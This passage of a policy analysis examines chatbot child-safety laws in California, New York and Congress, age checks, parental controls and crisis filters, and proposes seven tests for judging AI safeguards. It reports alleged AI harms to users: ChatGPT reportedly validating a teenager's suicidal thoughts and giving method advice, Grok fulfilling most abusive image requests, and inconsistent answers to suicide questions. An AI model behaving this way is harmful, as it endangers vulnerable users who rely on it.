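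SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, consists mostly of safeguards. Companies must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must also remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and suggest a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

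Industry groups concentrated on AB 1064. In a letter asking for a veto, a coalition led by the trade association CCIA (2025) acknowledged that amendments had improved the bill but objected to its vague definitions and its standards for what a company should know. The Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) reported that TechNet, another trade group, ran advertisements urging the public to ask for a veto. The bill's sponsor, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" for the bill's defeat in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

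On 13 October Newsom signed SB 243 and, hours later, vetoed AB 1064. He wrote that AB 1064's restrictions were so broad that the bill "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots. He promised to work on a new bill that would build on SB 243.

Newsom's reading of AB 1064 was plausible, because the bill's test was what a chatbot could foreseeably do, however rarely. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every million conversations with minors, and minors have five million conversations with it a day, it will do so about five times a day. The harm is therefore foreseeable even though the safeguards almost always work. The EU's later ban on nudification tools avoids this problem for general image generators by exempting those with adequate safeguards. Bauer-Kahan told Tech Policy Press that AB 1064 simply required chatbots for children to be safe by design. A court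 might have agreed with her, but a cautious company might have excluded minors rather than wait for a ruling.

OpenAI introduced parental controls during this debate. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. OpenAI announced the controls on 2 September and released them at the end of the month, two weeks before Newsom vetoed AB 1064. The lawsuit is more likely than the debate to have prompted the controls, because OpenAI announced them within days of the filing, though they also gave the bill's opponents a stronger argument. Newsom cited SB 243 in explaining his veto, so that law is much more likely than OpenAI's controls to have displaced the restriction.

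### From a ballot measure to Adam's Law

Early in 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. It covered age checks, risk assessments, audits and limits on content. A coalition of child-safety and technology-policy groups objected to a company writing its own rules, and the advocacy group Children Now complained of "numerous loopholes". The sponsors put the measure on hold, and legislators used its framework for new bills.

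On 10 September, Newsom signed one of them, SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI had argued a year earlier that Congress, not the states, should regulate AI, but it negotiated with the bill's authors and then endorsed the result, according to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026). Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part. Companies' involvement can improve a law's technical details, but it also lets them seek exceptions. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that technology companies were trying to word state chatbot rules to exempt some of their main products.

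The law, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets strict defaults from July 2027. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use a companion chatbot for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot sends no push notifications and usually does not remember earlier conversations. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, flattering a child excessively or claiming to be conscious. They must also assess risks before launch and hire independent auditors.

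Legislators both strengthened and weakened the bill over the summer. The final law covers simulated romance and encouraging a child to rely on a chatbot for emotional support, neither of which the June version expressly covered. But the June version required companies to tell a linked parent within 12 hours about a substantial risk of harm. Under the final law, if a child appears to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the company can either alert the parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. The final law also dropped the requirement that companies send every audit report to the attorney general, who must have a reason to request one.

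Forlini reports that Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it doesn't admit users under 18. The exemption covers most of the duties, but the final text still requires such a company to publish how it complies and to either check ages or give every user the protections meant for children.

New York chose a law closer to AB 1064. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October, bans a dozen "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that interact with minors, including sexually explicit messages, encouragement of secrecy, and suggestions that the chatbot has emotions or a real relationship with the child. The state can seek damages or have a chatbot shut down. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Common Sense Media's founder called it the strongest law of its kind in the country, while Justine Gluck of the Future of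 Privacy Forum said that several of its categories were broadly worded or undefined. For instance, companies have to guess how much praise for a child's homework would count as banned flattery.

| | Main rule | Checking a user's age | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1064 (California) | No companion chatbots for minors if listed harms are foreseeable | Left to the company | Vetoed in October 2025 |
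| SB 243 (California) | Crisis protocol for everyone, reminders for minors | None; extra duties apply if the company knows a user is a minor | In force, though Adam's Law replaces its rules for minors |
| Adam's Law (California) | Time limits, parental controls and reasonable measures against listed harms | Required, unless everyone gets the child protections | Signed; main duties start in July 2027 |
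| New York's law | No companion chatbots with listed unsafe features for minors | Several methods | Signed; starts in January 2027 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | No AI companions for minors | Required for all chatbot users | Approved by a Senate committee |

Senator Josh Hawley introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026. The bill goes furthest in limiting access and would create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to self-harm. Civil liberties groups called its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December.

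Congress was also divided over which other bills to pass. The House passed a package on children's online safety in June, which several senators called "toothless", and in August a Senate committee approved rival proposals that covered chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In September, the Speaker signalled that the House would not act on AI before the elections (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). None of this suggests that parental controls held up the GUARD Act.

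AB 1064's main ideas survived the veto in New York's law and, in part, in Adam's Law. The veto delayed California's stricter rules by about 18 months, since new laws there usually take effect in January. During that time the state had SB 243, whose effect nobody has yet measured. SB 243 requires companies to send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention starting in July 2027.

### Checking a user's age

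**Age verification** relies on evidence such as an identity document, a bank card or a digital credential. A company may compare the photograph on a document with a selfie to check that they show the same person. This can be very accurate for adults with documents, but many teenagers and some adults have none. It also creates records worth stealing. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that attackers had reached a contractor's systems and might have exposed identity photographs of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal against an age decision.

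**Age estimation** infers a person's age from their face or behaviour. A facial system is trained on photographs of people whose ages are known, then estimates the age of a new face. In a 2024 evaluation, NIST, which also tests facial recognition, found that the average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years, and that errors were almost always larger for women and girls. An error of three years can make a 16-year-old appear to be an adult. A company can admit fewer minors by requiring users to look at least 21, but many 18-year-olds will then have to prove their age with a document.

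Since early 2026, ChatGPT has estimated users' ages from signals such as the times of day they are active and how long their account has existed. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults. If it made that error among 1,000 users, 100 of them minors, and also mistook 5% of the adults for minors, it would give 12 minors the adult version and 45 adults the restricted one. Changing the threshold would reduce one of these errors and increase the other.

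California will rely mainly on a signal from the user's device. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device will send apps only the child's age bracket, which is one of four. A chatbot company therefore doesn't need to collect documents. But the signal is only as accurate as the information the parent entered, and a child may use a parent's device or one that nobody set up for a child.

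New York requires companies to use several age-check methods, including at least one that works without a government document, and to delete the age data after the check (LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). Deletion limits what thieves can take, as long as companies and their contractors do it.

A ban on minors and a special version for minors both need an age check. If the check mistakes 12 of every 100 minors for adults, those 12 will get past a ban too. The only way to avoid this problem is to give everyone the protections designed for children, which Adam's Law permits, but adults then lose features they may have good uses for.

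### Parental controls and crisis filters

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent and a teenager link their accounts. The parent can then turn off features such as memory, and gets an alert if the system detects that the teenager is in acute distress. Meta's version adds limits on time and on which characters a teenager can talk to. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose (2026) prefers such tools to bans and age verification because they address particular harms without cutting children off from useful products.

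But voluntary controls help only if a parent knows about them, sets them up and keeps them on. A teenager who hides a crisis from his parents may also hide an account. A Washington Post columnist who tested OpenAI's controls soon after their release got past them in minutes, and waited about a day for an alert about a worrying conversation. One journalist's test doesn't show how often the controls fail, but an alert that takes a day is of little use in an emergency. Adam's Law partly addresses the reliance on parents by making the restrictive settings the default, so they stay on if a child's parents do nothing.

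Alerts can also do harm. A child may be in distress because of a parent, and a child who expects the chatbot to report a conversation may stop asking for help. Adam's Law addresses the first danger by not requiring an alert that would put the child at risk of serious harm, but that risk is hard for software to detect.

A crisis filter uses a classifier to score a user's messages for signs of suicidal intent. If the score is high enough, the chatbot gives a crisis line number, changes how it answers, or passes the conversation to a human reviewer. The filter can miss someone who expresses suicidal intent indirectly, and it can wrongly flag a novelist or psychology student as being in danger.

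Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Clinicians had first rated how risky it would be to answer each question directly. ChatGPT and Claude didn't directly answer the riskiest questions, but all three chatbots were inconsistent on questions of intermediate risk. The study tested only single questions, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. That October, it reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI designed and graded this test itself, and because it chose hard cases, the 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

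A filter can also work as designed and still not protect the user. In its defence against the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The family alleges that the chatbot also gave him advice on suicide methods. The main safeguard in SB 243 is referral to a crisis service, and Raine's case suggests that this does little if the chatbot continues the conversation that prompted the referral. AB 1064 and its successors target that conversation, which is a good reason to prefer them to a law that covers only referrals and reminders.

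### Bans at Character.AI and in schools

On 29 October 2025, two weeks after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would stop people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The company faced several lawsuits, including one over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in Florida. It first limited minors' chats to two hours a day, then ended them in late November. Minors could still use other features, such as those for making stories and videos.

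Character.AI had already introduced crisis resources and notices about time spent, and could have kept adding safeguards, but it chose a stricter rule than the one California had just enacted. The lawsuits probably influenced the company more than the state did, because a judge had rejected its free-speech defence in the Setzer case that May. No one has published data on how many minors the age check missed, what those who left did next, or whether their mental health changed.

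The ban also had drawbacks for users. The Assembly committee's analysis quotes research in which people valued companion chatbots for comfort, constant availability and freedom from judgement, especially when they had little human support. The same research includes a warning that these relationships can crowd out human ones. Lawsuits and complaints describe terrible cases, but they don't show how common serious harm is among the millions of teenagers who use these products. Nobody can yet say, therefore, whether a ban prevents more harm than it causes. A ban is easier to justify for chatbots that simulate romance with children than for those that help with algebra.

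Schools have restricted AI for a different reason, to protect learning. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that in September New York City announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages. It is too early to see results. Districts can control their own classrooms and laptops much more easily than a student's phone at home, where most conversations with companion chatbots presumably take place.

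Evidence on what students lose is limited. A Stanford review that Education Week described in November found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did their work for them, though neither use helped consistently. This favours rules about how students use AI over a complete ban, but a teacher with 30 students may find a ban much easier to enforce.

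### Whether bans push minors to worse services

Opponents of bans often argue that minors shut out of a large, closely watched chatbot will move to a smaller one with weaker safeguards. This is plausible, because many companies offer companion chatbots, and people can run open models on their own computers with no age check.

The best evidence on age checks comes from pornography websites. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied internet searches in American states that had begun to require age verification. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%. Some people clearly looked for a way to avoid the checks. But the two sites started with different numbers of searches, so the percentages don't show whether total use fell. Most of the people searching were probably adults, who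 may have been avoiding the identity check rather than a ban.

Chatbots may differ in either direction. A teenager attached to a particular character may not want a substitute, and one who just wants someone to talk to may turn to a mainstream chatbot with better protections than the one he left. Following the minors who lost access to Character.AI would best answer the question, but no published study has done so. A survey of former users a few months later would have been one way to do it.

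Effective safeguards, like bans, may send minors to competing services. A 15-year-old may switch chatbots if the one she uses refuses to flirt with her or ends the conversation after an hour. California's two-hour limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child could use several companies' products for two hours each. If the worry is that minors will move to worse services, the remedy is to enforce the same minimum rules on small companies as on large ones. Device-based age signals could help because they reach every participating app, but they will not work on foreign websites that ignore them.

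## Tests for telling a mitigation from a delaying tactic

The AI disputes of 2019 to 2026 ended in four ways. Officials or legislators dropped or postponed some restrictions, conditionally lifted some that were already in force, and enacted others with the safeguard built in. The remaining restrictions were never close to passing, so a safeguard had little to displace. The table follows that order and leaves out China, where the government added labels without giving up any restriction.

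| Restriction at stake | Fix offered | Fate of the restriction | Measured performance of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington State: moratorium on facial recognition | Accuracy tests, warrants for tracking | Dropped in 2020 | No count of false matches or wrongful stops |
| EU: high-risk rules for deepfake systems | Machine-readable marks | Dropped in 2023 | 19 of 50 image generators used marks before the duty began |
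| India: permits for untested models | Labels and warnings | Dropped in 2024 after two weeks | Unknown |
| California: ban on releasing dangerous models | Published safety frameworks | Vetoed in 2024 | First summary of incidents due in 2027 |
| Britain: binding law on frontier models | Voluntary government tests | Postponed since 2024 | Dozens of flaws found, no release known to have been cancelled |
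| Virginia: ban on use by local police | A 98% score in a federal test | Lifted in 2022 | Effect on wrongful arrests unknown |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Philippines: blocks on Grok | Image filters | Lifted in early 2026 | Grok complied with 67% of testers' requests in late January |
| Italy: order against ChatGPT | Privacy notices, an age gate | Lifted in 2023 | The gate relied on the user's word |
| EU: duties for general-purpose models | A code of practice | Enacted with the code built in | One useful incident report, no figures on harm |
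| EU: ban on nudification systems | Exemption for adequate safeguards | Enacted with the exemption built in | Nine of the ten biggest sites still accessible on the first day |
| California: ban on risky companion chatbots for minors | Crisis referrals, reminders | Vetoed in 2025, partly enacted in 2026 | Not yet measured |
| United States: pause or licences for frontier models | White House pledges of 2023 | Never close to passage | Companies documented 53% of what they promised |
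| United States: federal ban on election deepfakes | Munich accord | Never close to passage | Platforms labelled 33% of test posts in 2025 |
| United States: Senate AI safety bills of 2026 | Federal tests, Joint Commitment | Stalled for other reasons | A few flaws fixed, recent results unpublished |

The last column contains little evidence about harm. The Grok figure comes closest, because each request the chatbot fulfilled produced the kind of picture that had led governments to block it. The figures for the White House pledges and the image generators count only measures companies had adopted.

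Bargaining power doesn't explain which fixes were good. Italy and the three Southeast Asian governments had the strongest position, since their restrictions were already in force, but accepted some of the weakest fixes.

### Seven questions

Each of these questions comes from a case where the lack of a good answer mattered.

1. Does the fix answer the objection behind the restriction? One way to find out is to imagine the fix working perfectly and ask who would still suffer. In Washington State, flawless facial recognition would still let the police identify people at a protest.
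2. Does it exist, and does it work now? Grok's filters were still failing when Malaysia and the Philippines restored the service.
3. Is success defined as less harm, with a figure set beforehand? Virginia set a figure, but for correct matches, when it is false ones that lead to wrongful arrests.
4. Can outsiders test it and publish the results? Reporters could test Grok's filters, but incident reports under SB 53 are confidential.
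5. Does it reach people who won't cooperate? A forger can avoid watermarks by choosing an image generator that doesn't add them.
6. Does the restriction return automatically, or by a set date, if the fix fails? It does under the EU's nudification ban, but it did not with the blocks on Grok.
7. Does the sponsor accept the fix as a legal duty? Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no law required it.

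Testing whether a fix works can be quick and inexpensive. Nemecek and colleagues generated five passages with an open Google model and Google's text watermark, then had another model paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals and none of the ten rewritten versions. The sample was tiny, and the test used an open-source copy of the watermark rather than Google's live service. But a legislator's office could run a larger version in an afternoon, before deciding what to give up in exchange for a watermark.

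Setting a figure beforehand takes more work, because the two sides have to agree on what counts as harm. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. They also suggest that companies report, perhaps six months later, what they did for each commitment and whether it led them to change anything.

### How the cases score

The next table scores each fix as it stood when officials gave up the restriction. Where officials enacted the fix and the restriction together, the table scores the fix as enacted. Several scores could arguably be one step higher or lower. For fixes that were laws, "partly" under "reaches the unwilling" usually means that the law binds everyone it covers but has gaps or weak enforcement.

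| Fix | Answers the objection | Works now | Figure for harm | Outside tests | Reaches the unwilling | Automatic return | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington's accuracy tests and warrants | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| EU marks on AI content | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| India's labels of 2024 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
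| California's safety frameworks | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Britain's voluntary tests | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Virginia's accuracy score | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's filters | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| ChatGPT's age gate and notices in Italy | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
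| EU safeguards against nudification | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| California's crisis referrals for minors | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| White House pledges of 2023 | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Munich accord | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Federal tests and Joint Commitment | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |

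Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because good results on the other tests can't make up for failing to address the objection. Virginia's rule, for example, does well on most of the tests but doesn't address the objection to surveillance. Most of the fixes address only part of the objection, so identifying the part left over matters more than the score. California's referrals didn't address the rest of the conversation between a child and a chatbot, and the White House pledges didn't address the decision to release a model after a bad test.

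Whether a safeguard is legally required is a poor test of whether it is a mitigation or a delaying tactic. Half of the fixes were legal duties, including Washington's act, which nobody is assigned to enforce, and the EU's marking rule, which OpenAI had recommended in place of something stricter. A company may welcome a duty that places little burden on it. Refusing a legal duty is more informative, because it suggests that the company wants to remain free to drop the safeguard. Britain relied on cooperation rather than a legal duty and lost access to new models for 17 days.

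The fact that outsiders can test a safeguard also proves little by itself. Anyone could have tried Italy's age gate or Grok's filters, but the governments restored both services without publishing a test. The criterion should be whether someone actually tested the fix before the government made its decision.

No AI case fully passes the test of having a figure for harm, so that test can't separate good fixes from bad ones in this group. It does show what negotiators have neglected. The cases differ most clearly in whether the fix worked at the time, whether it reached unwilling parties, and whether the restriction would return. The EU's nudification rule does best on these three tests combined, but it is days old, and its effect on the number of victims is unknown.

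### Cigarettes with filters

Older technologies have a longer record than AI. Fears about lung cancer hurt cigarette sales in the early 1950s, and manufacturers responded with filters. Filtered brands grew from 1.4% of the American market in 1952 to more than 40% by the end of the decade, according to *Illusion of filtration* (Cummings, Roberson and colleagues, 2023).

Tobacco companies seem to have been sincere in their early research on filters. *The intractable cigarette 'filter problem'* describes how they spent millions of dollars and hired DuPont, Dow and other chemical firms to find a filter that worked. In 1959 researchers at Philip Morris wanted one that would hold back at least half of the smoke particles without making the cigarette hard to draw on. The best filters made of the usual material caught 15% to 30% of the particles and let the harmful gases through. By the mid-1960s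 the designers understood that they were stuck because smokers got their satisfaction from largely the same substances that made them ill.

The companies then turned to tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. This greatly lowered the tar readings from testing machines. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, tested cigarettes on a machine that took one two-second puff a minute. But smokers drew harder or more often than the machine to get their nicotine, and many unknowingly covered the holes with their fingers or lips. According to company files cited by Cummings and colleagues, Philip Morris's research director had noticed in 1961 that smokers who switched to high-filtration cigarettes often smoked more of them.

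This measurement replaced a restriction on advertising. In the 1950s cigarette manufacturers competed with tar figures that nobody could compare, a contest that became known as the "tar derby", according to the National Cancer Institute. It ended in 1960 with what an FTC history calls a voluntary ban on advertising tar and nicotine. In 1966 the FTC told companies that they could state the figures again if they used the standard machine method and made no health claims. The decision was reasonable at the time because most public health officials believed that less tar meant less cancer.

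The FTC withdrew that guidance 42 years later. In its Federal Register notice (2008), it called the machine's figures "relatively poor predictors" of what a smoker takes in. All four major manufacturers opposed the withdrawal, arguing that the method should stay until regulators approved a replacement. Light and low-tar brands already made up 83.5% of sales in 2005, according to the American Legacy Foundation (2008), an anti-smoking group. A Dutch court has since affirmed that an official machine method understates smokers' exposure, according to *Protecting public health and the environment*.

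Some evidence does favor filters. *Systematic review with meta-analysis of the epidemiological evidence in the 1900s* pooled studies of smoking and lung cancer and found that people who smoked only filtered cigarettes had 31% less risk than people who smoked only plain ones. But many of the studies adjusted for the number of cigarettes smoked, which can hide the harm if people smoke more after switching. Cummings and colleagues add that filtered brands contained less tobacco, so the filter may not explain the lower risk. A panel of scientists who reviewed the evidence for the government in 2001 found no evidence that 50 years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health.

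Cigarette filters show a weakness in the seven questions. An independent body tested cigarettes and published a figure for every brand. The figures fell for decades, but they came from a smoking machine rather than from smokers. An AI company could similarly tune a content filter to a published list of abusive requests. Outsiders therefore need to test a fix as people use it, with requests that the company hasn't seen.

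### Catalytic converters

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 90% by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90% a year later. It did not specify how. A company that sold cars above the limits risked a fine of up to $10,000 per car. Carmakers eventually solved the problem mainly with the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that turns these gases into less harmful ones. In 1970 no carmaker had one ready for mass production.

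Legislators had reason to doubt carmakers who said they needed more time. In the early 1960s the companies told California they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from outside suppliers. Under state law, that approval made controls compulsory on 1966 models, and the carmakers then found they could meet the earlier date with their own designs. In 1969 the federal Justice Department accused them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case without admitting it.

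The deadlines of the 1970 act slipped too. The Environmental Protection Agency refused to postpone them in 1972, a court told it to reconsider, and in 1973 it granted a one-year delay. But it set interim limits for 1975 strict enough that carmakers put converters on most new American cars. Congress later granted further delays and relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect with the 1980 models and the one for carbon monoxide a year later. Each postponement came with a new date, and carmakers had to meet interim limits.

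New cars now emit roughly 99% less of these pollutants per mile than cars of the 1960s, although later rules and better engines account for part of that. Some drivers ruined their converters by using leaded petrol because it was cheaper. Volkswagen also cheated, by programming diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and reduce pollution only during the test. American researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road.

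| Question | Cigarette filters | Catalytic converters |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the objection | No, because smokers want much of what harms them | Yes |
| Works now | No | Not in 1970 |
| Figure for harm | Only for a machine | Close to it: a 90% cut in named pollutants |
| Outside tests | Yes, but on a machine | Yes, and later on the road |
| Reaches the unwilling | No, smokers compensated | Mostly |
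| Automatic return | No | Yes, cars above the limit were illegal to sell |
| Legal duty | No | Yes, over the industry's resistance |

The converter succeeded even though it failed the test of working now and its makers did not welcome the duty. Both exceptions have the same explanation, which is that Congress had not given anything up in exchange for the converter. The ban on dirty cars already had a start date, so the companies bore the risk that the device might not be ready. A fix has to work already if officials drop a restriction because of it, but it can still be just an idea if the restriction remains law and takes effect on schedule.

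### When self-regulation works

Research on voluntary programmes mostly concerns pollution. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) distinguish programmes backed by a threat of stricter rules, programmes that an industry starts to repair its image after a disaster, and programmes with no explicit reward or penalty. Nearly all AI commitments in the United States resemble the third kind, apart from the tests that companies accepted in 2026 after officials forced a model off the market.

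The effect of a threat of legislation is hard to measure. The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995. An early evaluation found that participants cut their releases more than other firms did, but later studies found little evidence that joining had caused the larger cuts. But comparing members with non-members can miss the effect of a threat, because a new law would bind both and both may act to avoid it.

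The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme operated without penalties. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* explains that the programme's codes contained over 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. A company could arguably satisfy the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Members graded themselves, and the trade association had not expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox warn that a common code can act as a smokescreen, because outsiders find it harder to tell careful firms from careless ones when all of them have signed up to it.

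*Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's study of the programme, summarises King and Lenox's results. In one of their models, members cut pollution more slowly than other firms. In another, which allowed for lasting differences between firms, membership had no significant effect. The paper also describes a more hopeful theory by Dawson and Segerson, in which enough firms may cut pollution to keep the programme credible even if many members do nothing, provided that a law would cost those firms more. The theory depends on legislators who would notice a failure and act on it.

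The same trade-association model worked differently in nuclear power. The industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, twice passed its assessment of a member to the federal regulator. In one case the regulator ordered a shutdown, according to King and Lenox. A plant manager who ignored the institute therefore risked losing the right to operate, whereas the chemical industry's association did no more than offer help to companies that ignored it.

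Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna found that outside certification under Responsible Care had no discernible effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covered 1,460 facilities between 1995 and 2010, found no significant effect on accidents either. These findings count against testing only whether outsiders do the checking, since the certifiers were outsiders but checked management systems rather than emissions or accidents.

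Responsible Care was a poor mitigation, but it didn't stop Congress from adding rules on chemical accidents to the Clean Air Act at about the same time. Those rules require companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe might happen and write a plan to prevent it. Coglianese and Nash (2006) point out that the programme had much in common with them. Similarly, the White House pledges of 2023 did not stop President Biden from making some testing reports compulsory.

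In most cases, a credible threat of restriction seems necessary to get developers to offer a safeguard, but the safeguard isn't necessarily a good one, as the blocks on Grok showed. Regulators need both the power to act and a measurement for deciding when to use it. A restriction that returns automatically after a bad result combines the two, because nobody has to fight for it again.

### Putting the restriction through the same questions

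A fair comparison holds the ban to the same tests as the safeguard. King County's ban on facial recognition addresses the objections to both errors and surveillance. But it doesn't cover city police inside the county, and police elsewhere have got round local bans with help from neighbouring forces. If neighbouring forces run the searches instead, a ban may reduce them by much less than its supporters think. No city has published a count of searches before and after a ban.

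Other restrictions do worse on these tests. A court struck down California's ban on election deepfakes, so the ban could not reduce any harm. The release ban in SB 1047 set no numerical threshold for unreasonable risk and didn't cover models still in testing. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors depends on an age check whose error rate is unknown.

The question about automatic return can be reversed for a ban by asking whether the ban ends by a set date unless new evidence supports it. Washington's moratorium bill would have passed this test, because its ban would have expired in July 2023. An expiry date gives the ban's opponents a reason to produce evidence that a system is safe, just as automatic return gives a company a reason to keep its safeguards working. If both the ban and the safeguard fail several of the tests, the choice depends on which would leave less harm and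 what drawbacks each would have, and a legislature may reasonably adopt both.

### Three objections

The first objection is that the seven questions were chosen to fit 14 known outcomes, which is largely true. Asking whether a fix works now also comes close to asking for the outcome itself. The cigarette and converter cases are only a limited check because their outcomes were also known, and they led to changes in the questions about outside tests and immature technology rather than simply confirming them.

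A better check is to predict results that nobody has yet. The EU's marking rule doesn't reach uncooperative people. If that matters as much as the scores imply, the share of all AI images with a mark should rise over the next two years, while the share of deceptive viral fakes with a mark stays low. The nudification ban should remove sites whose owners European authorities can find, but have little effect on sites with anonymous owners. If most deceptive fakes carry a readable mark by the end of 2028, the question about uncooperative people should get much less weight.

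The seven questions also contain a value judgement. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) argues that every scheme for judging policy contains value judgements and should make them visible. These questions measure harm to the people the restriction would have protected, but not the benefits a safeguard preserves, such as a useful chatbot or a detective's lead. Someone who values those benefits highly could accept a safeguard that does only moderately well on the questions, because their priorities differ more than their view of the evidence.

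The second objection is that the questions are unfair to promising techniques that are still new. Watermarks for text were weak in 2022 and have improved since companies began to deploy them. But a low score is only a reason not to give up a restriction for a technique yet, and developers can keep improving the technique in the meantime. The law on car exhausts did more to advance the catalytic converter than a finding in 1970 that the device wasn't ready would have done. Yew and Judge compare the use of safety research to hold off regulation with "backburning", in which firefighters deliberately burn land so that a wildfire finds no fuel. The research may be excellent, but the problem is that legislators agree not to regulate while it continues.

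The last and most serious objection is that delay can be right when evidence is thin. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators can still change a technology early on but don't know its effects, and by the time they do, the technology is entrenched.

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better than an immediate ban. A system has an even chance of being dangerous. A ban would prevent 20 units of harm a year if the system is dangerous, and would lose 8 units of benefits a year either way. The ban is therefore worth 12 units a year if the system is dangerous and minus 8 if it isn't, or 2 on average. Suppose a one-year study would settle whether the system is dangerous, and the government would then ban it only if it was. That policy would be worth 6 units a year on average after the study.

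| Policy over five years | Expected benefit |
|---|---|
| Ban now and never review it | 10 |
| Wait a year for the study, then decide | 24 |
| Ban now, study for a year, then decide | 26 |
| Wait, but nobody does the study | 0 |

Waiting for the study is much better than a permanent ban. A temporary ban is slightly better than waiting if researchers can study the system while it is off the market, but waiting is better if they can learn only from real use, as with many effects of chatbots on teenagers. If the study never happens, waiting is the worst of the four policies. A legislator who agrees to wait should therefore ask who will do the study, whether the company must hand over its data, and on what date the restriction takes effect if the results don't arrive.
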